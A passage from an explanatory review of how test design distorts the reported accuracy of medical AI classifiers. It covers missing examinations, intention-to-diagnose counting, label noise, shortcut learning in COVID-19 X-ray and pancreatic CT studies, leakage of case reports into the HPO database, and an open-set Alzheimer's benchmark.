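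Published gains from extra inputs may also be too large. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) surveyed studies that compared a multimodal model with a single-input one. Studies that tested a separate model for every input on the same patients reported smaller gains in AUC, by 0.026 or 0.034 depending on the adjustments. Without a model for every input, researchers may compare the multimodal model with a weak single-input model. Among the 60 studies that had a model based on structured clinical data, that model was the best single-input model or tied for best in 27.

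All of these experiments measure how useful an input is for patients who have it. Some researchers imitate a clinic more closely by removing inputs from only some of the patients. *A cancer-type-aware framework for robust multimodal survival prediction under missing modalities* removed gene-activity data from a random 20%, 50% or 80% of patients. It measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner. The C-index hardly changed (0.621, 0.618 and 0.627). Removing clinical text instead lowered it from 0.606 to 0.588 and then 0.568. However, the patients who lost an input were chosen at random, and patients who lack an input in a clinic are rarely a random sample.

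### Why tests are missing

Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so a test order is itself evidence about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how strong that evidence is, using the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. The study checked whether each patient was still alive about three years later.

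About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count that year. Of those, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. These figures imply that about 48% of the patients who died had been tested, compared with 33% of those who survived. Age explains part of the difference, but after adjusting for age, sex and race, the odds of death were still 1.45 times as high for patients who had the test, whatever its result, as for those who didn't.

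The time of the test mattered too. Few doctors order blood tests at 4 a.m. for patients they aren't worried about, and patients with a normal count at that hour had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. (91% to 93%).

Whether doctors ordered a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds of laboratory test in the study. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these kinds and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests. Doctors at the two hospitals typically order those at routine check-ups. A study that requires a white cell count will therefore tend to select sicker patients, and one that requires a cholesterol test healthier ones.

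*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "informative presence" when the presence or absence of a piece of data carries information about the patient's health, and "informative observation" when the timing or frequency of measurements does, as with the 4 a.m. blood counts.

Requiring plenty of data on each patient has a similar effect to requiring a particular test. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the scale anaesthetists use to grade general health) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A rule that admits only patients with enough laboratory data would therefore mostly exclude healthy people.

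Some tests are missing for reasons that have less to do with the patient. *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025) notes that hospitals routinely keep tissue slides for most cancer patients but often lack matching gene-activity data, partly because of cost and equipment. The patients who have the data may still differ from the rest, because a hospital that can afford gene sequencing may also treat different kinds of patients.

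### How dropping patients changes the AUC

Suppose a classifier reads an ECG, which every patient has, but the researchers keep only patients who also had an ultrasound scan of the heart. The classifier's input is the same either way, so any change in the AUC comes from the choice of patients.

In the earlier worked example, scores follow bell curves that average 0 for healthy people, 1.2 for people with a look-alike condition and 2.5 for people with the disease. Of the people without the disease, 70% are healthy. If doctors scan everyone with the disease, 90% of the look-alikes and 20% of the healthy, then look-alikes make up 66% of the scanned people without the disease, and the AUC is lower among the people scanned than in the whole group.

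Suppose instead that half the diseased patients have a mild form, with scores that average 1.5, and that doctors never scan them. Leaving them out raises the AUC.

| Who goes without a scan | AUC, all patients | AUC, scanned patients |
|---|---|---|
| Most healthy people, a few look-alikes | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mild cases | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| All of these | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since doctors tend to skip the scan for anyone who seems well. The two changes nearly cancel out, but 0.87 still overstates performance on the mild cases, where the AUC is 0.77.

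The amyloidosis study described earlier is close to a real version of this experiment. Its program read only ECGs, and its AUC was almost the same whether or not the controls had also received a heart ultrasound.

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) used the records of 20,000 hospital patients, including those with missing inputs. Each patient had up to four inputs: structured data, chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries. About 35% of the patients had no usable discharge summary. Of the patients with all four inputs, 20.7% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest.

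Their model predicted these readmissions with an AUC of 0.773 across all patients, and its AUC was highest among those with all four inputs. This could be because the model had more information about them, because they were easier to rank, or both. An and Jang's experiment does isolate the value of the information, but it has no test results for people who really lacked an input, because all 2,026 such people in their data went into the training set.

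A study could separate the effects of information and selection by reporting three AUCs: one for patients with all their inputs, one for the same patients with some inputs hidden, and one for patients who never had those inputs. The difference between the first two would be the effect of information. The difference between the last two would be the effect of selection, provided the hidden inputs matched those the other patients lacked.

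### Counting the patients without a result

A complete-case test calculates AUC and sensitivity only from patients who got an answer. Suppose a clinic scans 60% of the patients who have a disease, and a classifier reads the scans with a sensitivity of 90%. Of every 100 patients with the disease, 60 have a scan, and the classifier detects the disease in 54 of them. If the other 40 get no answer, the classifier has found 54% of the patients with the disease, but a complete-case test would report a sensitivity of 90%.

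An **intention-to-diagnose analysis** keeps in the count every patient whom the test was meant to diagnose. A diseased patient without a usable result counts as a false negative, and a non-diseased one as a false positive. There are milder ways to count the same patients, and in this clinic they give very different results:

| Treatment of patients without a scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
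| Left out | 90% | 90% |
| Counted as negative | 54% | 97% |
| Counted as positive | 94% | 27% |
| Counted as errors (intention-to-diagnose) | 54% | 27% |

The second row describes what happens to unscanned patients if the clinic sends them home, and the third row describes what happens if it refers them all to a specialist. The last row is a deliberately harsh count. It seems unfair to use it for patients whom no doctor planned to scan, because a person without the disease who has no scan doesn't get a false alarm from the classifier.

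The method makes more sense when a patient has the examination but it produces an unusable result. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, applied it to CT scans of the heart's arteries. A 3-by-2 table lists the numbers of positive, negative and unusable results separately for people with and without the disease. Of the 120 studies they examined, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough data to fill one in. The pooled sensitivity was 98.2% and the AUC 0.99 when unusable results were left out, but counting them as errors lowered these figures to 92.7% and 0.93.

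Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) used simulated data in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* to show that counting unusable scans as errors underestimates accuracy. Their objection is sound when the aim is to measure how well doctors detect narrowed arteries on usable scans. However, unusable scans should be counted when measuring how many patients with narrowed arteries leave the hospital with the right diagnosis.

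In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should settle this question before the study begins. In their invented example, 40 people with lung cancer have a CT scan and 24 of them cough during it, which can blur the image. How the study treats the coughs determines what its sensitivity figure measures. The scan's sensitivity is 70% if radiologists read the blurred images as they are, 75% if the study leaves out everyone who coughed, 90% if a cough counts as a positive result and 30% if it counts as an error.

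A study can also report more than one of these figures. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* assessed ChatGPT on 300 masses in or near the ovaries, counted inconclusive answers as errors in the main analysis, and also reported the results without them.

### What each treatment of missing inputs assumes

**Deletion**, the simplest treatment, gives the right AUC if the patients without the input are a random sample of all patients, or if the clinic will never use the classifier on such patients. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* (Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues, 2025) tested deletion on simulated studies with a known true AUC, after removing between 10% and 50% of the test results. Deletion worked well when results were missing by chance. When high results were more likely to be missing, it tended to underestimate the AUC, probably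 because many of the missing results belonged to the diseased patients who were easiest to identify.

**Imputation** estimates the missing value from the patient's other data. It assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if a doctor skipped the test for a reason that isn't in the record, such as how well the patient looked. In the simulations, standard imputation methods did well when samples were large and the patients' other characteristics were closely related to the test result. No method worked well when high results were more likely to be missing and the other characteristics were only weakly related to the result.

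A crude form of imputation enters "absent" for anything the record doesn't mention. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, warn that symptoms nobody checked for can then look the same as symptoms a doctor ruled out.

Imputation has two uses that are easy to confuse. Stahlmann's group used it to estimate what the AUC would have been if every patient had had the test. A classifier can also use it to fill in a missing value before making a prediction for a real patient. Any mistakes this causes should count against the classifier, because the imputation is then part of the product.

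**A missing-data indicator** tells the classifier whether the patient had the test. In a simple model with one test that may be missing and one measurement that everyone has, Sisk and Lin's group write it as

g(P(disease)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR

where g converts a probability to the model's scale, X is the test result (or an imputed value), Z is the other measurement, R records whether X is missing, and γ is the weight the model gives to that fact. Of the 36 methodological articles in Sisk and colleagues' review, 24 used an indicator or some summary of how often doctors had measured something.

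The indicator can improve predictions considerably. In the clinic that scans 60% of diseased patients and 30% of the others, a program that knew only whether a patient had had a scan would reach an AUC of 0.65. Its predictions would depend on which patients doctors suspected of having the disease, so if the clinic scanned everyone, the same program would score 0.50. Sisk's group warns that models using the indicator may not transfer to places with different testing habits, but sees no such problem if the habits stay the same.

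Liang and colleagues go further and correct the predictions for each pattern of available inputs. If patients with an X-ray but no discharge summary return to hospital three percentage points more often than the model predicts, the model can add three points to the predicted risk of every patient with that pattern. This assumes that the pattern will have the same relationship to risk in the next group of patients.

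**Models that accept any subset** of inputs don't need to estimate the missing ones. An and Jang's model uses each available input to estimate the patient's position on several scales, such as the degree of brain shrinkage, with a confidence for each position. It then averages the positions, weighted by confidence, and includes a starting value of 0 to keep patients with little data near the middle. Suppose that on one scale the starting value has a confidence of 1, the MRI gives a position of 2 with a confidence of 3, and the spinal fluid gives 3 with a confidence of 4. The combined position is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3) ÷ 8 = 2.25. Without the spinal fluid, it is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5.

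This calculation treats a missing test as no evidence. A patient whose doctor saw no need for a spinal tap gets the same position as one whose hospital doesn't offer them. An and Jang acknowledge that tests in Alzheimer's research are often missing because of cost, invasiveness or the patient's symptoms, but this part of their model doesn't use that information. It may therefore be less accurate than a model with an indicator for missing tests when both are used in the hospital where they were trained, but more reliable in a hospital with different testing practices. Neither their experiment nor Liang's compared the two approaches under such a change in testing practices.

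### When a fixed input is the right test

A test that requires an examination includes the right patients if the program will only be used on people who have had that examination. For example, a program that reads every ECG a hospital records is never used on a patient without one, so counting people who had no ECG as errors would not measure how well it works. The same is true of a program that reads mammograms in a screening programme. Fierenz and colleagues likewise recommend restricting the analysis to patients who can have the examination without problems when the study is about those patients.

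Fixed inputs also help compare two ways of reading an image. If one program received blood tests as well, a higher AUC would not show that it read the scan better.

Readers can judge whether the restriction fits the planned use only if the researchers describe that use. In *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI studies of heart imaging, Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state the setting where they expect doctors to use the program and the data it will receive there.

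Even when every patient has the same examination, the accuracy a test reports can depend on why they were examined. A screening programme invites everyone in an age group, while a hospital scans people whom a doctor is worried about. An AUC from hospital scans is the right figure for a classifier that will read hospital scans, but it may be wrong for screening. The hospital figure can also go out of date. If the classifier makes scans quicker to read, doctors may start ordering them for patients they are less worried about.

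Several inputs are much harder to guarantee than one. In An and Jang's data, 1,292 of the 3,318 people (39%) had all four inputs. A classifier that required all four could be tested on those people, but it could not classify the rest.

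## Tests built from selected and cleaned records

Researchers may leave patients out of a test even when they have had every required examination, because their photographs are blurred or experts disputed their diagnosis. Researchers also choose which archives to take cases from, and some use published case reports that the program under test can look up. In their review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) warn that vendors' chest X-ray collections may contain more obvious disease and better images than would be found in a screening programme, which can inflate the reported accuracy. But the relevant experiments have had mixed results.

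### Poor photographs

In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (2022), Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues tested a later, 184-class version of the skin program from the Seoul study of 10,426 growths. Two of the test collections came from hospitals, in Korea and Edinburgh, and a third consisted of 1,282 photographs posted to an internet forum about melanoma. The program's image-quality component classed 787 of the internet photographs as adequate and 495 as inadequate.

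| | Korean hospitals | Edinburgh | Internet, all | Internet, adequate | Internet, inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for malignancy | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| First answer correct (top-1 accuracy) | 54.5% | 64.0% | 39.2% | 43.2% | 32.9% |
| Sensitivity at a fixed threshold | 90.1% | 97.7% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 91.7% | 52.0% | 77.0% | 73.1% | 82.7% |

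Image quality, as that component measures it, explains only a small part of the gap between the hospital and internet results. Keeping only the adequate photographs raises the AUC from 0.800 to 0.810, still far below Edinburgh's 0.925. It raises top-1 accuracy by four points, but the gap to the Korean hospitals is fifteen points. Image quality could explain more of the gap than these figures suggest, because a professional photographer took the Edinburgh images and even an adequate phone picture may be worse than those.

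AUC did not differ significantly between adequate and inadequate photographs (P = 0.51). But the sensitivities imply that only 38 of the inadequate photographs showed cancers, and the confidence interval for their AUC runs from 0.72 to 0.85, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Photo quality had a clearer effect at the fixed threshold, which Han's group had set to catch 90% of the cancers in the Korean images. The program missed 22 of the 85 cancers (26%) in adequate photographs and 18 of the 38 (47%) in inadequate ones. It also raised fewer false alarms on the inadequate photographs. Its malignancy scores seem to have been lower for poor photographs, whether or not they showed cancer. Lowering both sets of scores hardly changes the AUC, but it makes the program miss more cancers at a fixed threshold.

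Six general physicians diagnosed the same photographs and correctly identified the condition in 35.8% of the adequate ones and 38.4% of the inadequate ones. This makes it less likely that the inadequate photographs showed harder conditions.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of patients. Benign growths are easier to mistake for cancer than most rashes are, and they made up about a third of the non-malignant images from Korea but 77% of those from the internet. This difference may help explain why the Korean AUC is so high. It can't explain the gap between Edinburgh and the internet, because every non-malignant image from Edinburgh showed a benign growth. People who post to a melanoma forum may have growths that look more worrying than the average benign growth in the Edinburgh collection, but the study did not measure this.

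Han and colleagues also tested the program on 340 photographs from consecutive teledermatology patients in Chile. Its top-1 accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists in an earlier study. Thirty-five of the photographs (10.3%) showed conditions the program had not been trained on, which capped its accuracy at 89.7%. It was right on 51.8% of the other 305, so the untrained conditions lowered its accuracy by about five points. They lowered it by only half a point on the internet photographs, where they made up 1.3% of the images. The Chilean photographs included only four cancers, too few for a useful AUC.

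A curated test can still be hard. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) introduced a set of expert-selected images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, covering a range of skin tones and some uncommon diseases. Leading dermatology AI programs did badly on it, especially on dark skin and uncommon diseases.

In eye screening, some photographs are too poor to read. Cataracts cloud the view of the retina and small pupils let in too little light. Both become more common with age, so the people with unreadable photographs are not a random sample of those who attend. A test that drops these photographs measures accuracy for a clinic that has a perfect quality check and can re-examine everyone whose photographs fail it. Real checks make mistakes, and Han's group cites one for skin photographs that rejects 50% of the poor images and keeps 80% of the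 good ones. Suppose an eye clinic used a check with those rates on 1,000 people, 150 of whom had poor photographs. It would ask 245 people to come back, 170 of them unnecessarily, and the classifier would still receive 75 poor photographs. An intention-to-diagnose analysis would count all 1,000 people.

### Cases on which experts disagree

Lung nodules are small round spots on a CT scan, and a few are early cancers. Much of the research on classifying them uses LIDC-IDRI, a public archive of 1,018 chest CT scans. Up to four radiologists rated each nodule from 1 (highly unlikely to be malignant) to 5 (highly likely), with 3 meaning indeterminate.

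A two-class classifier needs every nodule labeled benign or malignant, so researchers usually count low ratings as benign and high ones as malignant, and drop the nodules in between. In *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021), 949 of 2,505 nodules, or 38%, were in between. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) excludes nodules with an average rating between 2.5 and 3.5 and, after some other filters, keeps 809. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* uses the median rating and leaves the intermediate nodules out of its scores. The 2021 paper lists earlier studies that extracted between 891 and 2,669 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, so two AUCs from that archive may come from quite different tests.

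The averaging rule for subgroups shows how much the missing nodules could matter. Suppose all 949 uncertain nodules turned out to be benign, and a program had an AUC of 0.95 against the 1,044 clearly benign nodules and 0.75 against the uncertain ones. Its AUC against all the benign nodules would be 0.855. Some of the 949 would actually be cancers, and leaving those cancers out also makes the malignant group easier to classify.

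Causey, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans*, measured part of this effect. They always dropped nodules rated 3. In one comparison they also dropped those rated 2, and in the other they counted them as benign. The AUC of their main image network was 0.974 without the 2s and 0.938 with them. Their four other models also scored lower with the 2s included, by 0.018 to 0.050.

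These differences are only a rough guide to the effect of the test set, because the researchers retrained the models for each comparison. All five models also used the same two small validation sets, of about 104 and 132 nodules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The abstract's AUC of about 0.99 comes from the comparison that excluded the 2s, the doubtful cases. In that comparison, a model that used only nodule size reached 0.963, which left little room for a more sophisticated model to do better. With the 2s included, size alone reached 0.940, slightly higher than the image network.

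Chen, Deppen and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomic 'Stress Test'*, tested a commercial nodule program on 321 indeterminate nodules that doctors had gone on to biopsy, of which 196 were malignant. The program had previously performed well on nodules found by chance. On the biopsied nodules, its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for an established clinical formula. A model that combined the program's score with the patient's age, the nodule's location and whether it had a spiky edge reached 0.75.

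The gap between 0.67 and Causey's 0.97 doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity, since the programs, the patients and the source of the labels all differ. 0.67 would also be too low for a clinic that sees every kind of nodule, because doctors rarely biopsy the obviously harmless ones.

A cleaner comparison comes from outside medicine. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) grouped messages by how strongly annotators agreed on whether each was offensive, then tested a classifier on each group. Its F1 was 0.860 on the messages with the most agreement and 0.574 on those with the least. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, because when annotators are nearly evenly split, the majority answer used as the correct label is less certain.

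### Wrong labels

That uncertainty is the best argument for removing doubtful cases. Some of their labels are wrong, and a wrong label makes a correct answer count as a mistake. Counting pairs, as before, gives the size of the effect. Let α be the share of patients labelled diseased who are really healthy, and β the share of patients labelled healthy who are really diseased. If mislabelled patients get the same range of scores as other patients with their true condition, then

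measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If a program's true AUC is 0.95 but 10% of each group is mislabelled, the measured AUC is 0.86. Correcting the labels would raise it to the true value without any change to the program.

Label errors might explain much of the low AUC on the internet skin photographs. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers in the hospital collections, but for the internet photographs Han's group relied on the votes of four dermatologists and a plastic surgeon, who had the photographs, the patient's history and sometimes other test results. The formula gives a measured AUC of 0.80 for a program with a true AUC of 0.925 if α and β add up to about 0.29, for example if 27% of the supposed cancers were harmless and 2% of the supposedly harmless conditions were cancers. That error rate is high but not absurd for judging skin cancer from phone pictures, and nobody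 can rule it out without biopsies.

The formula assumes that the labelling errors are independent of the program's errors. But the panel and the program were given the same photographs, so both may have mistaken the same dark mole for a melanoma, and the test would count the program's answer as correct. Shared mistakes like this raise the score, and correcting those labels would lower it.

LIDC-IDRI has the same weakness, because its ratings are radiologists' opinions of the scans. Causey and colleagues describe their program's accuracy as commensurate with the radiologists' analysis, but the test measures agreement with those radiologists and can't show whether the radiologists were right. *Experimenting with Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020) calls the archive's labels weak and untrustworthy. To address this, the study dropped low-resolution images, highly doubtful images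 and nodules with a median rating of 3, but that doesn't correct the labels of the remaining nodules.

Dropping a case because its label is wrong is easier to defend than dropping it because experts found it hard. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reviewed 74 cases with discrepancies and excluded three because the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. A nodule rated 3 doesn't have a wrong label in that sense, since the radiologists correctly recorded that they couldn't tell.

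*Uncertainty-driven training* gives label noise as its reason for excluding such nodules. Forcing them into one class or the other would produce many wrong labels. But the exclusion also removes nodules that are hard to classify, so a higher AUC afterwards could come from cleaner labels, easier cases or both. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, also drops the 3s but warns against reading this as an improvement in clinical reliability, because clinics have to deal with indeterminate nodules.

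To separate the two effects, researchers would have to put the excluded nodules back in the test, and for that they would need a definite diagnosis of each one from a biopsy or years of follow-up. LIDC-IDRI can supply only a few of these diagnoses, because it has diagnostic data for 157 patients, according to *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (2022).

Researchers can also clean the training set and leave the test set alone. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) used tissue images that seven annotators had labelled. Removing the images on which only four or five annotators agreed from the training set made little difference to performance. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the urgency of a patient's problem, puts disputed cases in a separate group. Of 369 conversations from one source, 308 went into the main test and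 61 into the disputed group. For the disputed cases, the test compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the physicians' judgements, so a case can be scored without a single right answer.

### Diseased and healthy cases from different collections

Even with perfect labels, a program can score well on a test by recognising where an image came from. Images in one archive often share a type of scanner, a way of positioning patients and a style of annotation. If all the diseased cases come from one archive and all the healthy ones from another, a program that recognises only the archive has an AUC of 1. If 90% of the diseased cases and 10% of the healthy ones come from the first archive, the same program still has an AUC of 0.90. In a hospital where everyone has the same kind of scan, its AUC would be 0.50.

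Early programs for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays learned from data of this kind. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such programs to find out what they responded to. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures from other websites, and the negative images from an archive of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The programs performed well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

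DeGrave and colleagues also tried to remedy this by taking both groups from the same region. They trained programs on positive and negative images from Valencia, but these programs also performed well on familiar sources and poorly elsewhere. The Valencian images still came from two archives, which covered different periods and different sets of hospitals.

A fall in performance on new data doesn't prove that a program was recognising which archive an X-ray came from. X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually clear disease, so the Spanish positives may have been harder to classify. To check, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, but the gap in performance remained. Simpler networks had the same gap, so the model's complexity didn't explain it either.

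The researchers then altered the images directly. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the archives. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the programs' predictions shifted towards the diagnosis of the X-ray each letter came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two archives had been positioned differently.

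The programs may also have learned something about the disease. When DeGrave's group trained another network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, it changed the letters and borders and also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. The group concluded from these experiments that only a minority of the programs' performance came from real signs of the disease.

External validation, which tests a program on data from elsewhere, would have exposed most of this problem, but perhaps not all. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the American and the Spanish data. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, for example, a program could gain accuracy in both by recognising men.

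A simpler check is to remove the organ and see whether the program still works. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, did this with a program for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans. They took 82 normal scans from one public collection and 82 scans with tumours from another. They then trained and tested the same kind of network on four versions of the scans:

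| What the network received | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The pancreas alone | 0.82 | 0.73–0.92 |
| The whole scan | 0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| The scan with the pancreas blanked out | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Image noise, with no visible anatomy | 0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |

A network that had learned to recognise pancreatic cancer should do little better than chance on scans with the pancreas blanked out, but this one did at least as well as it did on whole scans. This isn't quite a perfect test, because Mahmood and colleagues replaced the pancreas with zeros, which leaves a hole in its shape, and a tumour can also distort the tissue around it. The noise images avoid both problems. The researchers subtracted neighbouring slices of the scan and averaged small patches of what remained, so that only the texture from the scanner and its software was left.

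The normal scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the cancer scans from General Electric machines, a difference that could produce such a texture. The test was small, with about 17 scans in each of five rounds, but an AUC of 0.98 on pure noise is too high to be due to chance. Even the AUC of 0.82 for the pancreas alone may be too high, since the cropped organ also carries scanner noise. All the networks did significantly worse on scans from another 116 patients, all taken with the same model of scanner.

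Careful curation can prevent this problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond to a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 patients from other patients in a dataset, any classifier could use the same property to do so. The networks could separate the patients in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had put together, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A classifier may well score lower on those three datasets than on COVIDx, but the lower score would be more accurate.

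### Test cases that are already in the reference data

Some diagnostic programs look diseases up in a reference database instead of learning from patients. For these programs, the source of a test case matters in a different way. Ahmed and colleagues studied this in their work on observation bias.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a database with a standard vocabulary of symptoms and a list of each disease's typical symptoms. Each entry in a disease's list cites a source, often a published case report. A program called a ranker compares a patient's symptoms with every list and sorts the diseases by how well they match.

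Suppose doctors publish a report on a child with a rare disorder, and researchers turn the child's symptoms into a test case. Separately, the curators of HPO read the same report and add those symptoms to the disorder's list. The ranker then compares the child's symptoms with a list partly built from them. Splitting the data by patient wouldn't reveal this problem, because the ranker never trained on the child.

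Ahmed and colleagues mainly used a ranker based on Resnik similarity. For each of the patient's symptoms, it finds the closest match in the disease's list. An exact match scores 1, and a match through a broader category scores less, depending on how specific the category is. The disease's score is the average of these match scores. If a child's three symptoms score 1, 0.6 and 0.2 against the right disease, the disease scores 0.6. Once the curators have copied all three symptoms into its list, it scores 1, the highest possible score.

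The study measures success by **mean reciprocal rank**. A case scores 1 if the correct disease comes first, ½ if it comes second, 1/10 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it doesn't appear. Three patients whose diseases came first, second and tenth would average 0.53. The study averages the cases within each publication first, so that a report on twenty patients counts no more than a report on one.

The researchers started with 6,503 published cases and six releases of HPO from October 2021 to June 2026, and looked for cases whose report HPO had begun to cite during that time. They kept 991 of these, from 154 publications, for the final test. Each patient's symptoms stayed the same throughout, and only the database changed.

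| Release of HPO | Evidence from the patient's own report | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Last one before HPO cited the report | Not yet added | 0.26 |
| First one to cite the report | Included | 0.84 |
| First one to cite the report | Removed | 0.05 |

A ranker that always put the right disease about fourth would score 0.26, and one that always put it twentieth would score 0.05.

Removing the report's evidence lowers the score to 0.05, below the earlier release's 0.26, because the later release still differs from the earlier one in other ways. Other diseases had gained entries and become stronger competitors, and the weight of each symptom had changed. The removal also deleted every entry that cited the report, even if other publications supported the same entry, so the right disease could end up with less evidence than it had at the start. The gap between 0.05 and 0.26 remained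 when the researchers held the list of diseases and the structure of the vocabulary fixed, so newly added diseases were not the cause.

To allow for these other changes, they compared how the score changed from the earlier release to the later one with and without the report's evidence. It rose by 0.582 with the evidence and fell by 0.212 without it. The effect of the report is the difference between these changes, which is 0.793 when calculated from unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 0.751 to 0.835). Each case's own report raised the score in 974 of the 991 cases and lowered it in none.

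Several controls point to the report itself as the cause:

- Over the same period, cases whose reports HPO had not begun to cite gained only 0.002.
- Removing the report's evidence about competing diseases, while keeping its evidence about the right one, changed the result by 0.001.
- Invented symptoms that matched the real additions in number and specificity did far less than the real ones, which came out ahead by 0.772.
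- Two other rankers showed the same pattern, with effects of 0.427 and 0.797.

When the researchers removed only the entries that no other publication supported, the effect was 0.372, less than half the main result. They could run this version on only 868 of the cases, so the stricter removal may not account for the whole difference.

The study doesn't show how common the problem is, since its cases were chosen because HPO had started to cite them. A test made from unpublished hospital records wouldn't have the problem. A citation identifies only the report, so when a report covers several patients, an entry may have come from someone other than the test case.

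None of the three scores is a good estimate of how well the ranker would do on a new patient today. The 0.84 is too high because a new patient's symptoms are not in the database. The 0.05 is probably too low because that test withheld published knowledge about the disease that a doctor could use. The 0.26 estimates how well the ranker would have done before HPO added the report, so it is the right figure for claims about diagnosing those patients at that time. For claims about today's patients, researchers would need to test the current database on people whose cases are unpublished.

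## The Alzheimer's benchmark that lifted these restrictions together

Most of the experiments so far relaxed one restriction and kept the others. Clinical AIBench, a benchmark for programs that diagnose Alzheimer's disease, both adds unknown classes and lets the available examinations vary. In *OpenClinicalAI*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark and a program, also called OpenClinicalAI, that they had designed for it. In a second paper with the same short title, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared the program with seven others. The group concludes that programs with excellent closed-set results do much worse in a realistic setting, and the 2021 paper adds that solving the closed task well is "not much help" with the real one.

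### Two tests from one group of volunteers

The data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), the research cohort that An and Jang also used. The benchmark covers 9,593 visits by 2,127 people at 67 sites in the United States and Canada. Each visit counts as a separate case with one of four labels: Alzheimer's disease, cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment (measurable memory loss with other abilities preserved) or significant memory concern.

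| Label at the visit | Training set | Closed test | Open test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,781 | 305 | 305 |
| Cognitively normal | 2,205 | 411 | 411 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0 | 0 | 4,357 |
| Significant memory concern | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Total | 3,986 | 716 | 5,353 |

The open test has two known and two unknown classes, so its openness is 18%, the same as several tests described earlier. But 87% of its visits belong to the unknown classes.

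The researchers sorted the information from each visit into 13 kinds, including medical history, cognitive tests, blood tests, MRI, two types of PET scan, genes and spinal fluid. Few visits had all 13, and the researchers did not fill in the missing data. Programs that need an MRI could not use 122 of the 716 visits in the closed test, so the researchers discarded those visits when evaluating these programs. In the open test, 744 of the 5,353 visits had no MRI.

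### How OpenClinicalAI reaches an answer

OpenClinicalAI can work with whatever examinations a hospital offers. It proceeds in steps:

1. Start with the person's basic information, such as age, family history and symptoms, and the records of any earlier visits.
2. Calculate probabilities for Alzheimer's, normal and unknown. Give a diagnosis if Alzheimer's or normal reaches 95%, and answer "unknown" if that reaches 80%.
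3. Otherwise, recommend more examinations and add the results of those the hospital can perform. If it can perform none of them, add a cheap, common examination instead.
4. Go back to step 2. If there is nothing left to add, answer "unknown" and refer the person to a clinician.

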